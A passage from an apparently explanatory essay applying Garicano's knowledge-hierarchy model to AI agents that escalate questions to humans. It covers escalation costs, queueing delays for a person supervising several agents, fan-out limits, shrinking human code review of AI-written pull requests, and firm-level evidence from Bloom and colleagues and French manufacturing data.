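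A general customer service inbox is more likely to have a falling hazard rate. Once the agent knows about refunds, passwords and late deliveries, the remaining requests are varied and individually rare. Learning about one does little to reduce the others, and giving up some of that knowledge adds comparatively few questions.

The next table puts numbers on the three patterns. A question falls from 6 minutes to 1.5, and human time costs $100 an hour throughout:

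| Pattern of problems | Escalation share | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with an end: f(z) = 2(1 − z), c = $4 | 4% → 64% | 14 → 58 seconds |
| Exponential: λ = 4, c = $4 | 10% → 40% | 36 → 36 seconds |
| Long tail: 1 − F(z) = 1/(1 + z), c = $0.40 | 20% → 40% | 72 → 36 seconds |

The effect on escalation can also change direction as asking becomes easier. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, study a firm with workers and experts in which problems of every difficulty are equally common. Pay rises with the square of what a person knows, so each addition to a person's knowledge costs the firm more than the last. Among other uses of AI, they consider using it to help experts reply faster, for instance by drafting an answer. A wrong draft saves no time, because the expert then has to answer in the usual way.

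Suppose that an expert's answer used to take as long as a task. The AI saves 60% of this time, but 20% of its drafts are wrong, so the average answer takes 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6 of a task. With values for wages that Xu and colleagues use in their figures, their formulas give the following results:

- At 1.0 per answer, workers escalate 19% of problems, and experts spend 0.19 on each task.
- At 0.6, workers escalate 51%, and experts spend 0.31.
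- At 0.3, which a better AI might achieve, workers escalate 76%, and experts spend 0.23.

The demand for experts therefore rises before it falls. It peaks when workers escalate half of all problems, which is also where the hazard rate, measured per dollar of learning cost, is lowest. Xu and colleagues conclude that firms should not cut senior staff early because they expect AI to reduce the need for them. In this example, a firm that did so would have too few experts while questions to them were increasing.

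None of these papers measures how the hazard rate behaves in real work. A company could get some idea by sorting the past questions in its records by type and checking whether a few more instructions would have prevented most of them. If so, it should expect faster answers to make its experts busier once it trims the agent's instructions.

### When learning becomes cheaper too

When learning becomes cheaper, escalation falls and solver time falls in proportion to it. If the cost of teaching the invoice agent drops from $4 to $2 and each question still takes the accountant six minutes, the share of invoices escalated drops from 10% to 5%, and the accountant's time per invoice drops from 36 seconds to 18.

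Bloom and colleagues show that workers' autonomy rises even if learning also becomes cheaper for managers. A manager who costs less to train is also cheaper to ask, but the firm pays for the manager's working time as well as their knowledge, and that time costs as much as before. W therefore falls by a smaller percentage than c, and teaching the workers becomes more attractive.

In practice, the learning cost and the helping cost often fall together, as they did for Claude Code. With exponentially distributed problems, the escalation share depends on the ratio of the learning cost to the helping cost, so it rises if the helping cost falls by a larger factor. The solver load depends only on the learning cost if λ and W stay the same.

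If the accountant's answers take three minutes instead of six and teaching costs $2 instead of $4, the agent still escalates 10% of invoices. The accountant's time on these questions falls from ten hours a week to five, which a count of questions would not show. If answers instead take a minute and a half and teaching costs $2, the number of questions doubles to 200 a week, and the accountant again spends five hours on them.

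In the exponential case, then, a rise in questions shows only that the cost of help has fallen faster than the cost of knowledge.

Garicano's version gives similar results. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and λ/c doubles from 5 to 10, the escalation share stays at 35% and the span doubles from 5.7 to 11.4.

### When the human's time becomes dearer

Human help can become more expensive because each question takes longer or because each minute costs more. Both make it worthwhile to ask less, but they affect the human's day differently.

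If each question takes the accountant 12 minutes instead of six, the best escalation share falls from 10% to 5%, and the accountant still spends ten hours a week on questions. If questions still take six minutes but the accountant's time is worth $200 an hour instead of $100, the share also falls to 5%, but the weekly total drops to five hours. In both cases the company should spend $3.00 per invoice on teaching the agent, up from $2.30.

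An hour of someone's time can be valuable because of what else they could do with it, even if no wage is paid. If an accountant is free for only a few hours a week, time spent on one question is unavailable for others. The same constraint applies in the case study in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), where several agents share one human and a policy has to determine whose question that person answers.

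In the knowledge hierarchy, workers respond to dearer help by learning more, because they always know when they are stuck and the firm has to solve the problem anyway. An agent has another option, which is to act on an answer that may be wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) models this choice. An escalation costs the human some labor, a wrong action costs more than that, and a correct action costs nothing. The agent does best to escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

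1 − (cost of the human's labor / cost of an error).

Suppose that paying a wrong invoice costs $100. If the accountant's six minutes cost $10, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If they cost $20, it should ask only when it is less than 80% sure. The higher price reduces escalation at once, without any teaching, but the company makes more errors because the agent now settles invoices alone when it is between 80% and 90% sure.

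The same rule predicts that an agent will ask more as soon as help becomes easier to get, even if its knowledge hasn't changed. The improved menu would therefore not cut the accountant's ten hours all the way to one. How far they fall depends on how many invoices the agent had been settling with moderate confidence.

The rule works only if the agent judges its own accuracy well and takes the cost of asking into account. In *Act or Escalate?*, the expected cost rises the more the agent misjudges its accuracy. A question-answering experiment gives reason to doubt that models take the cost of asking into account. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models could ask an expert but might lose points for the wait. With a waiting penalty of 0.8 points, a model that maximized its expected score would never have asked, but the models asked in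 between 20.3% and 96.2% of cases.

Four models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, asked for help more often when waiting for it began to carry a small penalty, with increases of 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1.5 points reduced Gemma's rate only from 62% to 56%, even though every request then lost points. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed help-seeking only slightly or reduced it.

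Confidence did affect how often the models asked. With no waiting cost, they asked in 38.3% to 97.9% of the cases where they were least confident and in at most 52% of those where they were most confident. The four models whose asking rose most are small and have open weights, and larger models may respond better to prices. A company that uses models like these four can't rely on mentioning the price in the instructions when its accountant becomes more expensive. It would have to set the confidence threshold in software outside the model or train the model to follow one.

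## Which cost is falling: writing, answering, waiting or finding the right person

The helping cost in Garicano's model is only one part of the cost of asking, and AI has cut some parts far more than others. Suppose an agent that buys parts for a factory doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time for a set of pumps. It has to write a question and get the purchasing manager's attention. The manager has to work out which pumps it means, think and reply, while the order waits. If the manager doesn't know either, the agent has to find someone who does.

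| Part of the cost | Who bears it | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | The worker | An agent can write one in seconds |
| Notifying the solver | The solver, who breaks off other work | Sending a message costs almost nothing, but the interruption is the same |
| Understanding and answering | The solver | AI can summarize the background or draft a reply, which the solver still has to check |
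| Waiting | The worker, and everyone whose question comes later | Little, since the wait depends on how busy the solver is |
| Finding whom to ask | The worker, and any solver who gets the question by mistake | Software can search old records for someone who handled a similar case |

The solver's own time has several parts. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) studied people who operate several robots at once and divided the time spent on each robot into four parts: checking which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part. They expected the first two parts to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more to watch and more situations to keep apart. A menu of ready-made answers, like the one in Claude Code, saves typing and perhaps some thinking, but a user with six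 agents still has to remember what each one is building.

### More requests, the same reviewers

Code review shows what can happen when AI helps people send requests faster. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it goes into the product. Its author may already understand the change, so it isn't a question in Garicano's sense, but it takes up a colleague's time as a question would.

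*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. By the end of the study period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

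The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, people were still doing more reviewing than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company now had 310, and these percentages imply the following numbers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
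| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers covered much of the rest, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

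A solver in Garicano's model spends the same time on every question. These reviewers seem to have given many requests less attention, which reduces the time spent helping without making the work any easier. Delays also grew, though less sharply. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

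The thinner reviews did not visibly damage the code. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-authored changes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had unusually favorable conditions, with no limits on AI spending and many new code repositories.

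Human reviewers have also paid less attention to code elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another human reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

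The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that automating answers, in this case by using AI for code review, removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. The paper's interviews suggest that people often adopt AI review tools because the volume of pull requests has already become a problem.

### A queue in front of one person

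Garicano's firm never has a queue, because it can employ as many solvers as it needs. Someone who runs several agents alone has a fixed number of minutes in an hour. Suppose each agent asks two questions an hour at random moments, and an answer takes three minutes on average, with some much quicker and some much slower. The person can then answer 20 questions an hour. If q questions arrive each hour and answering times follow an exponential distribution, the standard queueing formula gives a mean response time of

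1 / (20 − q) hours,

counted from the moment an agent asks until it has its answer.

| Agents | Questions per hour | Share of the person's time | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 9 | 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The helping cost is three minutes in every row. With nine agents, a question waits 27 minutes before the person gets to it.

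Garicano's formula for the span of control would give this person ten agents, since each needs six minutes of help an hour. Their questions would fill the whole hour, which would work if each one arrived just as the person finished the one before. When questions arrive at random, the queue for ten agents never reaches a stable length, so the person needs some idle time to keep the waits short.

Making questions easier to write can quickly overload such a person. If eight agents each ask 2.25 questions an hour instead of 2, the person's work increases by an eighth, but the mean response time doubles from 15 minutes to 30. At 2.5 questions each, the person can no longer keep up.

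Most of the delay caused by an extra question falls on other agents. With eight agents, the question takes three minutes to answer and its sender waits 15 minutes, but it adds about an hour to the other agents' total waiting time. That added time is six minutes with five agents and four and a half hours with nine. An agent that considers only its own wait will therefore ask too often.

Faster answers shorten the wait, even when they lead agents to ask more questions. If answers take half as long and agents ask twice as often, the person answering is as busy as before, but the mean response time with nine agents falls from 30 minutes to 15.

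All these figures assume that agents find other work while they wait and keep asking at the same pace. If they stop work until the answer comes, they can't ask anything new, which keeps the queue short. Nine such agents wait about seven minutes per question and lose 19% of their time. With twenty, the wait is half an hour and ten of them are idle at any moment. The eleven extra agents raise the number at work only from 7.3 to 10.

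### Fan-out

Researchers on human-robot interaction have their own measure of the span of control. They call it fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood proposed the equation

fan-out = activity time / interaction time,

where activity time is how long a robot works effectively after a command and interaction time is how long the person spends on it. Nobody can drive two cars, because a car needs steering nearly all the time it moves. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after many. A robot that works for 30 minutes per command and takes three minutes of attention has a fan-out of ten, the same answer as Garicano's formula.

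In Olsen and Wood's experiments with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

They had first tried to measure how long a robot could run if its user ignored it, but this overestimated how long users left robots alone. Users stepped in early when they expected a problem, or gave short, safe instructions because they didn't trust the robot with longer ones. A person with several coding agents may do the same, so counting only the questions that agents ask would understate how much attention the agents take.

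Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the fan-out equation. In their version,

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1,

where neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. If that is 27 minutes and each intervention takes three, the limit is ten vehicles. An average wait of two minutes lowers it to 6.4. The formula is cautious, because it counts a vehicle's wait as if it used up the operator's time, although two vehicles can wait at once.

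They applied it to a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones. Including waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them, with queueing a smaller cause. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, this inattention cut capacity by 36%. In a knowledge hierarchy, a solver learns of a problem as soon as a worker asks, but a user can easily overlook a question in a window that isn't open.

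Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queue example, that limit allows seven agents, which wait an average of ten minutes for an answer.

Average workloads can make supervision look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help a single robot needed while learning four manipulation tasks, and estimated from this that ten robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. It did not test ten robots together, and it warns that such averages don't give an upper limit on how long a robot waits when several need help at once.

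### Delay and the number of layers

A question passed up a hierarchy may wait at every level. If each of three layers takes 15 minutes to respond, a problem that only the third can solve takes 45 minutes. Beggs (2001), in *Queues and Hierarchies*, studies the trade-off between this delay and labor costs when workers differ in the range of tasks they can perform. A hierarchy saves money because unskilled workers can handle most tasks, but it delays tasks that must pass through several layers to reach someone who can do them.

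*Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages* (Chen and Suen, 2015) adds delay to Garicano's model by assuming that the firm loses more revenue on a problem the higher up it is solved. When delay becomes more expensive, people at every level should learn more. Those at the bottom should learn the most, because a problem they solve doesn't wait at any level above. The firm should also have fewer layers, and each manager should supervise more people.

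Higher waiting costs and higher answering costs therefore have partly opposite effects. Both make workers solve more problems alone. But in Garicano's solution, a higher helping cost makes solvers learn less and narrows their span, while in Chen and Suen's model, a higher cost of delay makes solvers learn more and widens their span. A forecast that treats "communication costs" as a single quantity could therefore get the span wrong even if it correctly predicts whether those costs rise or fall.

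Chen and Suen compare their predictions with data on Colombian manufacturing plants from 1981 to 1991, using exports as a sign that delay is costly. After allowing for size and productivity, they find that exporting plants had fewer layers and paid higher wages at every level. The difference in layers is 0.02 in the simplest regression, against an average of 2.5 layers, and 0.2 when they predict exporting from how many other plants in the same region and industry export. The result for spans is significant only with the second method. Exporters also differ from other plants in ways besides urgency, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

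### Search, work or ask

An agent that lacks an answer can often look for it, and it may have other parts of the task to do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Wang, Liu and Wang, models both options. Each agent handles one purchase for a manager but doesn't know one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating each supplier's total price. It can also submit a question, which the manager may answer while the agent works. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

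The model has four separate costs:

- a delay cost for every period in which the task is unfinished;
- a search cost for each attempt to find the requirement in the records;
- a submission cost for each question, which represents the interruption;
- an answering cost, which the manager incurs only on replying.

Distinguishing between submitting a question and answering it matters because an agent can keep searching after it asks. If it finds the requirement before the manager replies, it withdraws the question, so the manager has been interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

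The agent doesn't know whether the records contain what it needs. Let p be the probability that they do, and r the probability that one search finds the requirement if it is there. After j failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

p·r·(1 − r)^j / (1 − p + p·(1 − r)^j).

With p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, this starts at 30% and drops to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% after each successive failure.

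For an agent with no other work left, the best policy consists of two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while its question is pending. A pending agent should search again whenever the manager is away and

chance of success × (answering cost + cost of the expected wait) > search cost.

Suppose the answering cost and the delay cost per period are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The expected wait is then two periods, so a successful search saves 3. Searching is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%, which allows five attempts with the probabilities above.

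The submission cost doesn't appear in this condition, because an agent that has already asked can't get it back. But it strongly affects the first threshold. With a submission cost of 1.5 or less, the agent should ask before it has looked anywhere, then keep looking while it waits for an answer. It should ask after one failed search if the cost is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

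Other work can also make an agent ask sooner. Take an agent whose first search either finds the requirement or proves that it isn't in the records, with even odds. Submission, answering and a period's delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is again available half the time. These are the total costs of its two options:

| Work left besides the missing requirement | Search first | Ask at once |
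|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do may as well spend the period searching. If it has work left, it must delay that work to search, but it can keep working while the manager answers a question. The extra work therefore makes asking a better first move than searching, and the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

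The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the agent with one period of work left had to stop searching once it asked, asking at once would cost 4.00 and searching first would cost 3.60, so it would search first. When it can withdraw the question, asking at once costs 3.55, so it asks at once. The manager again has to answer more often, but the task finishes sooner. Wang and colleagues conclude that judging an agent by how rarely it asks is a mistake.

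Both effects also occur when agents can search repeatedly. An extra unit of work raised the number of answers in at least 88% of the settings examined, and the option to withdraw raised it in 19% to 40% of them.

### Several agents with one manager

An agent that considers only its own interests ignores the delay it causes others. A central controller could try to correct this by giving each question a priority score based on the task's urgency and the chance that a search will succeed. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score, calculated for each task separately, always leads the controller to the right question.

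Their counterexample uses three purchases. A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its requirement. B has a delay cost of 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of success. C has a delay cost of 0.5 per period, and only the manager knows the answer. The manager is always available.

| Purchases waiting | Manager answers A first | Manager answers B first |
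|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first because its question is urgent. Once C is added, the manager should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. While the manager answers B, A will probably solve its own problem by searching, and the manager can then turn to C. If the manager answers A first, both B and C will probably still need an answer.

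A controller could find the best plan by working through every possible combination of states, but their number grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy avoids this by solving only small problems exactly:

1. Calculate the cost of each task if it had the manager to itself.
2. Calculate the cost of each pair of tasks if they shared the manager. The extra cost compared with step 1 is the pair's price of shared attention.
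3. Add up the single costs and the prices of all pairs to estimate the future cost of the whole batch.
4. In each period, choose the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost, then repeat with the new situation.

Suppose two agents can do no other work until their manager answers them. Their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The manager should first answer the agent with the higher delay cost, and the other then waits two more periods on average. Sharing the manager therefore adds 2 to their combined expected delay cost.

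The policy is optimal when at most two tasks lack their requirement. Its cost is at most twice the optimum once no further search can succeed.

In 864 synthetic batches of three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was never more than 1.87% above it. It saved 18% compared with always asking in order of urgency, 31% compared with asking in random order, and 29% compared with letting each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

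Most of those savings come from choosing well between searching and asking for each task. A policy that chose well but ignored congestion was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, though it was 21% above in the worst batch. Congestion matters more with more agents. In a separate set of simulations, accounting for it saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. The policy that accounted for congestion used fewer answers, because a successful search also frees the manager to help someone else.

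Wang and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, make the purchases. It extracted prices from messy lists, read packets of documents and chose a supplier, while the policies determined only when each agent searched, worked or asked. A script played the manager. The model made no mistakes in any condition, so the differences in cost came from coordination alone.

The pairwise policy saved nothing compared with always asking when the manager was always available and the search cost was high. It saved 27% when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and the search cost was low. When the manager was rarely available and the search cost was high, it saved 11% compared with the policy that ignored congestion. That figure comes from only ten batches and varied widely between them, but the model predicts a saving of 9.4%, which makes the result more credible.

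A company would have to estimate how often its managers are available. In the model, when the availability estimate was 0.2 too low, the pairwise policy did slightly worse on average than the policy that ignored congestion. The model also assumes that agents never act on a requirement they aren't sure of and that every answer they receive is correct. Real managers often answer several questions in one sitting, too, which would make it useful to have the questions ready beforehand.

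Some companies already adjust how readily they escalate questions depending on how many people are available. According to Wang and colleagues, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when it is short of staff.

### Words that shorten the answer

Before a solver can answer, they have to work out what the question is about. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, study how a shared vocabulary reduces this part of the helping cost. In their model, a salesman meets customers and describes their problems to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of words, so each word covers a group of problems, and the engineer needs more time to identify the problem when the group is large. If the words have frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, and cover n₁, n₂ and so on problems, the expected diagnosis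 cost is

p₁·d(n₁) + p₂·d(n₂) + …,

where d(n) is the cost of finding the right problem among n. The best vocabulary has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

Suppose 80% of a purchasing agent's questions are about delivery times, 10% about prices and 10% about warranties. The agent and the manager share only two labels, and the diagnosis cost equals the number of topics a label covers. If delivery has its own label and prices and warranties share the other, the average diagnosis cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If warranties have their own label and delivery and prices share the other, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

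In a knowledge hierarchy, the frequencies that matter are those of the questions that reach the solver. Once the agent has learned the usual delivery times, it stops asking about them, and the precise label for delivery is wasted. A company that teaches its agents more should therefore also revise the labels and templates for their questions.

A vocabulary that suits one group may suit another badly. Crémer and colleagues recount how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots thought the word excluded them. As a result, the Army crews didn't think they were breaking the rules by being there, and the fighter pilots didn't expect them.

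Crémer and colleagues show that two groups should share either all of their vocabulary or none of it. A common vocabulary lets the groups help each other but describes each group's own problems less precisely. Groups with separate vocabularies need a manager who knows both to translate. The Broad Institute, a genomics research center, chose a common vocabulary in 2002–2003 because its scientists and engineers could not understand each other. Its managers then spent less time on coordination.

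Besides reducing how much each worker needs to know, hierarchies translate between departments, and AI might weaken this second purpose. If a language model can put a software team's question into terms that the finance department uses, the team no longer needs a manager who knows both departments' terms, though the finance department still has to find time to answer.

### Straight to the specialist

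When a company can identify problems easily, as in Carmona and Laohakunakorn's model of screening, workers no longer have to pass questions up the hierarchy one level at a time. A problem that only the third solver in line can handle then takes one consultation instead of three.

The average saving is smaller than this suggests, because most questions never get that far. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 people, each layer of solvers answers 82% of the questions that reach it. The average question therefore takes only about 1.2 consultations, so sending every question directly to someone who can answer it would save less than a fifth of the solvers' time.

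The larger benefit is that solvers can specialize. All 145 first-layer solvers in that firm learn the same range of problems, which costs 0.35 units of output per solver. If the firm could sort questions into five fields at no cost, each solver would need only a fifth of that knowledge. The firm would save about 40 units, nearly 7% of its net output, and still solve as many problems.

Specialists, however, can't cover for one another. Suppose 16 agents send 32 questions an hour to two people, who each need three minutes per answer. If both people can answer everything and take the next question in line, the mean response time is about eight minutes. If each can answer only their own half of the questions, it is 15 minutes, because one may have a queue while the other has nothing to do. Easier routing reduces how much each person has to learn but makes waits longer, unless the company also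 keeps more of its specialists' time free.

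## Evidence from firms on cheaper communication and cheaper knowledge

By the early 2000s, many manufacturers had bought both networks that linked their sites and software that gave their staff better information. In Garicano's model, these two technologies should have opposite effects on autonomy, so Bloom and colleagues measured them separately.

### Who decides in about 1,000 factories

In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers with a commercial database of the technology at each site, which left a sample of 950 firms in the United States and seven European countries.

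The interviews covered three outcomes:

- Plant managers' autonomy: how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. Bloom and colleagues combined the four answers into one score.
- Workers' autonomy: whether workers mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task. They did so in fewer than 8% of plants.
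- Span of control: how many people reported directly to the plant manager, typically about seven.

Two kinds of software serve as proxies for cheaper knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's data on stocks, orders, machines and finance into one system. If a fire shuts down a supplier of filters, a plant manager can use it to see how many filters are left and which orders need them first, without calling headquarters. Design software (CAD/CAM) helps production workers and engineers solve problems on the shop floor. Intranets, meaning leased data lines or similar links between a company's sites, serve as the proxy for cheaper communication.

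Planning software might also make communication cheaper, so Bloom and colleagues had questions added to a survey of IT managers at German and Polish manufacturers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the managers' agreement averaged 3.8 for the statement that the software gave top management better information, and 2.8 for the statement that it sped up messages from top management to employees. A difference of this kind is enough for the test, which assumes only that each technology lowers one cost more than the other.

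These are the estimated effects of having each technology, after allowing for country, industry, size, education and other differences between firms:

| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | +0.19 standard deviations | | |
| Design software | | +10 percentage points | +28% |
| Intranet | −0.19 standard deviations | −4 points (not significant) | −2% (not significant) |

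The model predicts the direction of every significant effect in the table. It makes no prediction about how intranets affect the span.

The evidence that intranets reduce workers' autonomy is weaker. Bloom and colleagues state in their abstract that communication technology reduces autonomy for workers too, but their main estimate for workers is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate is significant at the looser 10% level in several alternative versions of the analysis.

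Firms with planning software were also more likely to have an intranet, and the two had opposite effects on plant managers, so analyzing either one alone understated its effect. When Bloom and colleagues included only one technology at a time, the estimates shrank to +0.17 for planning software and −0.16 for intranets. The number of computers per employee, a common measure in earlier research, had no clear effect.

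An effect of 0.19 standard deviations is modest. If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, installing planning software would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. Bloom and colleagues also calculate that average autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations if the share of firms with the software rose by 20 percentage points, an increase proportional to the gap in computer equipment between Europe and the United States. They call this substantial because the share of employees with degrees would have to rise by 38% to have the same effect. But that comparison makes the software look powerful partly because the estimated effect of education is also small.

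### Which came first

The survey covers only one point in time, so the causation could be reversed. A headquarters that already makes most decisions has more reason to lease lines to its plants, and this alone could explain the result for intranets.

To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used two instruments, meaning outside factors that affect whether a firm buys a technology but should not otherwise affect who makes its decisions. The first is distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading seller of planning software, was founded. Firms nearby tended to adopt the software earlier. The second is the price of leased lines, which differed between countries because some had opened their telephone markets to competition sooner than others. High prices should matter most in industries that rely heavily on intranets.

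Both instruments gave effects in the predicted direction, but the estimates changed greatly in size. The estimate for planning software rose to 1.88 standard deviations, and the estimate for intranets became −2.77. Taken literally, the first figure means planning software would lift an average plant to about the 97th percentile of autonomy, which is hard to believe.

The problem is probably that neither instrument predicts adoption well. Economists often look for an F-statistic of at least 10 before they trust an instrument. The published coefficients imply F-statistics of about 5 for distance, in a sample of only 161 firms, and about 3 for line prices. With such weak instruments, the estimates can be far off. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.4 for planning software and includes zero for intranets.

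One check does support the distance instrument. Distance from Walldorf predicted whether firms used SAP's planning software, but not whether they used its competitors'. If firms near Walldorf were simply more modern, they should have bought more of both. Distance also did not predict firm size, computers per employee, education or intranets.

### Other reasons to centralize

Firms may centralize decisions for reasons that have nothing to do with economizing on knowledge. Bloom and colleagues compare their model with three other accounts, which differ in what they predict for people lower in the hierarchy:

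| Account | Planning and design software | Intranets |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge hierarchy: technology changes the cost of knowing or of asking | More autonomy | Less autonomy |
| Coordination: units can arrange things among themselves | More autonomy | More autonomy |
| Incentives: headquarters gets better information and has less need to rely on managers whose aims differ from its own | Less autonomy | Less autonomy |
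| Automation: machines take over the routine tasks | Less autonomy | No clear prediction |
| Found for plant managers | More autonomy | Less autonomy |

Only the first account predicts both results. The opposite signs also make many hidden differences between firms less plausible as explanations. For instance, if firms with unusually good management adopted every new technology and also trusted their plant managers more, intranets should also have been associated with greater autonomy.

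Bloom and colleagues further tested the coordination account on firms where coordination should matter more: multinationals, firms that operate in several industries, and firms whose headquarters and plant are in different places. The effects of the technologies were no different in these firms.

The incentive account is harder to dismiss, because one version of it predicts the same signs. A company that can measure results well can let managers decide and reward them for what they achieve, but it has less reason to let them decide if it can instead watch their work closely. If planning software mostly improves the measurement of results, and an intranet mostly helps headquarters follow the work, then autonomy would rise with the software and fall with the intranet, even if nobody ever needed help with a problem.

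Bloom and colleagues had no firm expectation about which kind of monitoring each technology improves. When they controlled for the share of plant managers' pay that came as a bonus, the two effects stayed almost the same, at +0.193 and −0.187. They acknowledge that this test is crude because some incentives don't work through pay; for example, a manager may work hard for good results to avoid losing the job.

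The survey also recorded authority, which differs from autonomy in the model. A plant manager may know that a machine is worth buying and still need headquarters to approve the purchase. Bloom and colleagues did not observe how often managers asked for help or how long answers took, so the study links cheaper communication to who decides but does not show whether the number of questions changed.

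### Layers in French firms

Another prediction is that when a firm grows, knowledge in its existing layers will rise if the firm adds no new layer of managers and fall if it adds one.

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, looked for this pattern in most of French manufacturing from 2002 to 2007. They sorted employees by job category into up to four layers: owners who receive a wage, senior managers, supervisors, and a bottom layer of clerks and blue-collar workers. They used wages to measure knowledge.

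Firms that grew without adding a layer paid higher average wages in every layer, while those that grew and added one paid lower average wages in every layer they already had. Firms that shrank showed the reverse. The theory correctly predicts the drop in wages, which is a fairly demanding test because people could easily assume that successful firms pay everyone more.

These firms lowered average wages by changing whom they employed, without cutting individuals' pay. Firms that added a layer tended to hire less experienced people, while firms that grew without adding a layer hired people with more formal education, especially at the bottom of the hierarchy.

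These firms grew, with no measured change in either the helping cost or the learning cost. The data contain wages, hours and job categories but no record of the questions workers asked, and Caliendo and colleagues say they did not design the study to establish causes. The study supports the trade-off behind the model, in which knowledge higher up replaces knowledge lower down, but doesn't test what happens when the helping cost falls.

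Evidence on the shape of organizations is similarly indirect. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite work on American law firms in which Garicano and Thomas Hubbard found that more knowledgeable managers worked with more knowledgeable subordinates and led larger teams. Among 300 large American companies, chief executives came to supervise more people directly between 1986 and 1998, and fewer layers separated them from division heads. Caliendo and colleagues found that French firms also became flatter. The model predicts that managers will supervise more people and firms will have fewer layers when knowledge becomes cheaper, but other researchers attribute the American trend to stronger competition.

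Bouziri and Diaye (2014), in *A Test of Garicano's Knowledge Model*, noted that few papers had tried to test the model's predictions at the level of firms and workers. They tested two of these predictions using French data that link employees to their employers.

### Training that reduced the questions

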